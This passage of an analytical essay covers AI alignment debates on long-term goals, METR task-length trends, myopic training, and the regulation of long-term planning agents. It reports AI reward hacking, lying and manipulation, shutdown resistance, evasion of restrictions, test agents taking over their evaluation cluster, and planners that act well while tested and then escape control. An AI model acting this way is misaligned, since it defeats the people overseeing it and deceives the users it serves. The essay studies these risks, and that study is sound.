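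Christiano has become much more worried since 2023. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. This is close to his earlier prediction that successful systems would want reward, so he can share much of Soares's concern without accepting that long tasks are the cause. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of an interview with him (2026), Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

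### What the growth in task length shows

AI models can now do much longer tasks than when Soares and Christiano had this argument. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with 50% reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

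The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

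A model can have a long time horizon without foreseeing distant events. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert needs to complete it, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent can do this by responding well to each new problem, without predicting any of them.

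This is the kind of persistence that Soares described, and METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. So Soares was right that models able to complete longer tasks would also be better at getting past obstacles. Christiano didn't dispute that, and METR's tests can't settle what the two disagreed about, because the instructions supply the goal and the score depends on whether the model reaches it. A model that will pursue any goal it is given could get the same score as one with a stubborn goal of its own.

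Evidence about persistence outside these tests is mixed. Most shutdown resistance disappeared when researchers made their instructions clear, which fits Christiano's picture of goals that people can set. Anthropic's models sometimes worked around restrictions that nobody had asked them to evade, which fits Soares's picture better. In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded in nearly the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Soares predicted that AIs would see people as obstacles, so these agents had the persistence he described but had not yet extended it to people.

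The growth has been fastest where computers can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score too. We would expect this gap if much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can store only what its rewards measure.

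Success also varies with the kind of work, even for tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These are estimates from the company's own work, but they suggest that task length alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

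In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much we can learn from current AIs mostly seeming nice. If their good behaviour consists of habits, it may not carry over to situations very different from training, such as one where AIs greatly outnumber people.

### Borrowing people's foresight

An AI may not need long-term goals to help with a long-term project if people can supply the foresight. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes each next step and cares only about the reward it gets for that proposal. If the person can recognise good steps, and the AI can't seize control of the reward, its best strategy is to propose steps that lead towards the billion dollars.

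This depends on good steps being easier to recognise than to find. When they aren't, Carlsmith expects the AI to propose steps that look good but don't work, which is less dangerous than steps chosen to help it take over. Carlsmith also thinks much useful safety research consists of fairly short tasks, such as finding bugs or running experiments, so it doesn't require AIs with long-term goals.

Carlsmith lists several good reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Some important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to ensure that an AI cares only about its next reward, and someone could easily turn such an AI into an agent with long-term goals. Such an AI may also be less effective than one trained directly on long-term results.

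Training directly on results that take a year to arrive is difficult, because developers can't wait through many attempts. They could instead judge whether short-term work seems likely to produce the long-term result and reward it accordingly, much as in MONA. Carlsmith points out that an AI trained this way might come to care about the long-term result itself. The judgements are also imprecise. For example, a person may be able to tell that a company is likely to succeed in three years, but not whether it will cause serious harm on the way, so the training could instil a goal that ignores the harm.

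Evan Hubinger has defended a related idea, in which an agent fully understands distant consequences but has no goals about them. One example is an agent whose only aim is to give the answer a particular person would give. If that person is good at planning years ahead, the agent must be able to reason about such plans too. It would have myopic preferences without myopic cognition, which is the reverse of an agent that relies on amortized foresight.

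In an online exchange, a commenter argued that this combination is very unnatural, because an agent that can reason about distant consequences will by default use that reasoning to pursue some of them, and will then have a reason to deceive people who might interfere. Hubinger agreed that this could happen by default but not that it had to. He thought one could describe an agent that only imitates, and that the hardest part was finding a training process that reliably produces one. The commenter doubted that the description made sense, because imitating a good planner involves so much planning.

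Neither offered experimental evidence. If the commenter is right, approval feedback becomes riskier as agents get better at predicting their overseers, because predicting a far-sighted overseer teaches an agent far-sighted reasoning. An agent that only learned habits from the overseer's ratings would avoid this problem but handle unfamiliar situations less well.

### Would a rule against long-term planners cover habits?

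The difference between planning and stored foresight could also matter in law. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

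They treat agents trained by reinforcement learning as one kind of long-term planning agent. On that reading, the rule could cover a capable agent that never simulates the future, as long as its training rewarded distant results. This makes sense, because the incentive comes from the rewards, and value estimates can encode it without any planning. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, instead describes these agents as capable of strategic thought and action over long periods. A developer could argue that an agent with only habits doesn't think strategically and so is exempt.

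*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses a broader definition of long-term planning. A system qualifies to the degree that its developers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both. An agent that habitually makes a copy, checks it and deletes the oldest copy would qualify to some degree, even if it predicted nothing. A simple backup program would too, so a law based on this definition would also need a capability threshold.

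The hardest cases are agents that get their foresight from people. An agent trained with MONA receives no credit for later rewards, and an agent that only imitates experts may receive no rewards at all, yet either could carry out a months-long project. A rule based on how far into the future an agent's rewards extend would miss both. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This would cover both kinds of agent but wouldn't distinguish safer training methods from more dangerous ones.

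Cohen and colleagues support a ban partly because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable planner. A planner could work out that it is being tested and behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. An agent with only habits couldn't reason this way, so we could learn more from testing it, although it might still have learned to behave differently when it sees signs of a test. To claim an exemption on these grounds, a developer would have to show that the agent doesn't look ahead, which nobody can yet do for a large model. Regulators could more easily check how the developer trained it, including how long after an action a reward could still reinforce it.
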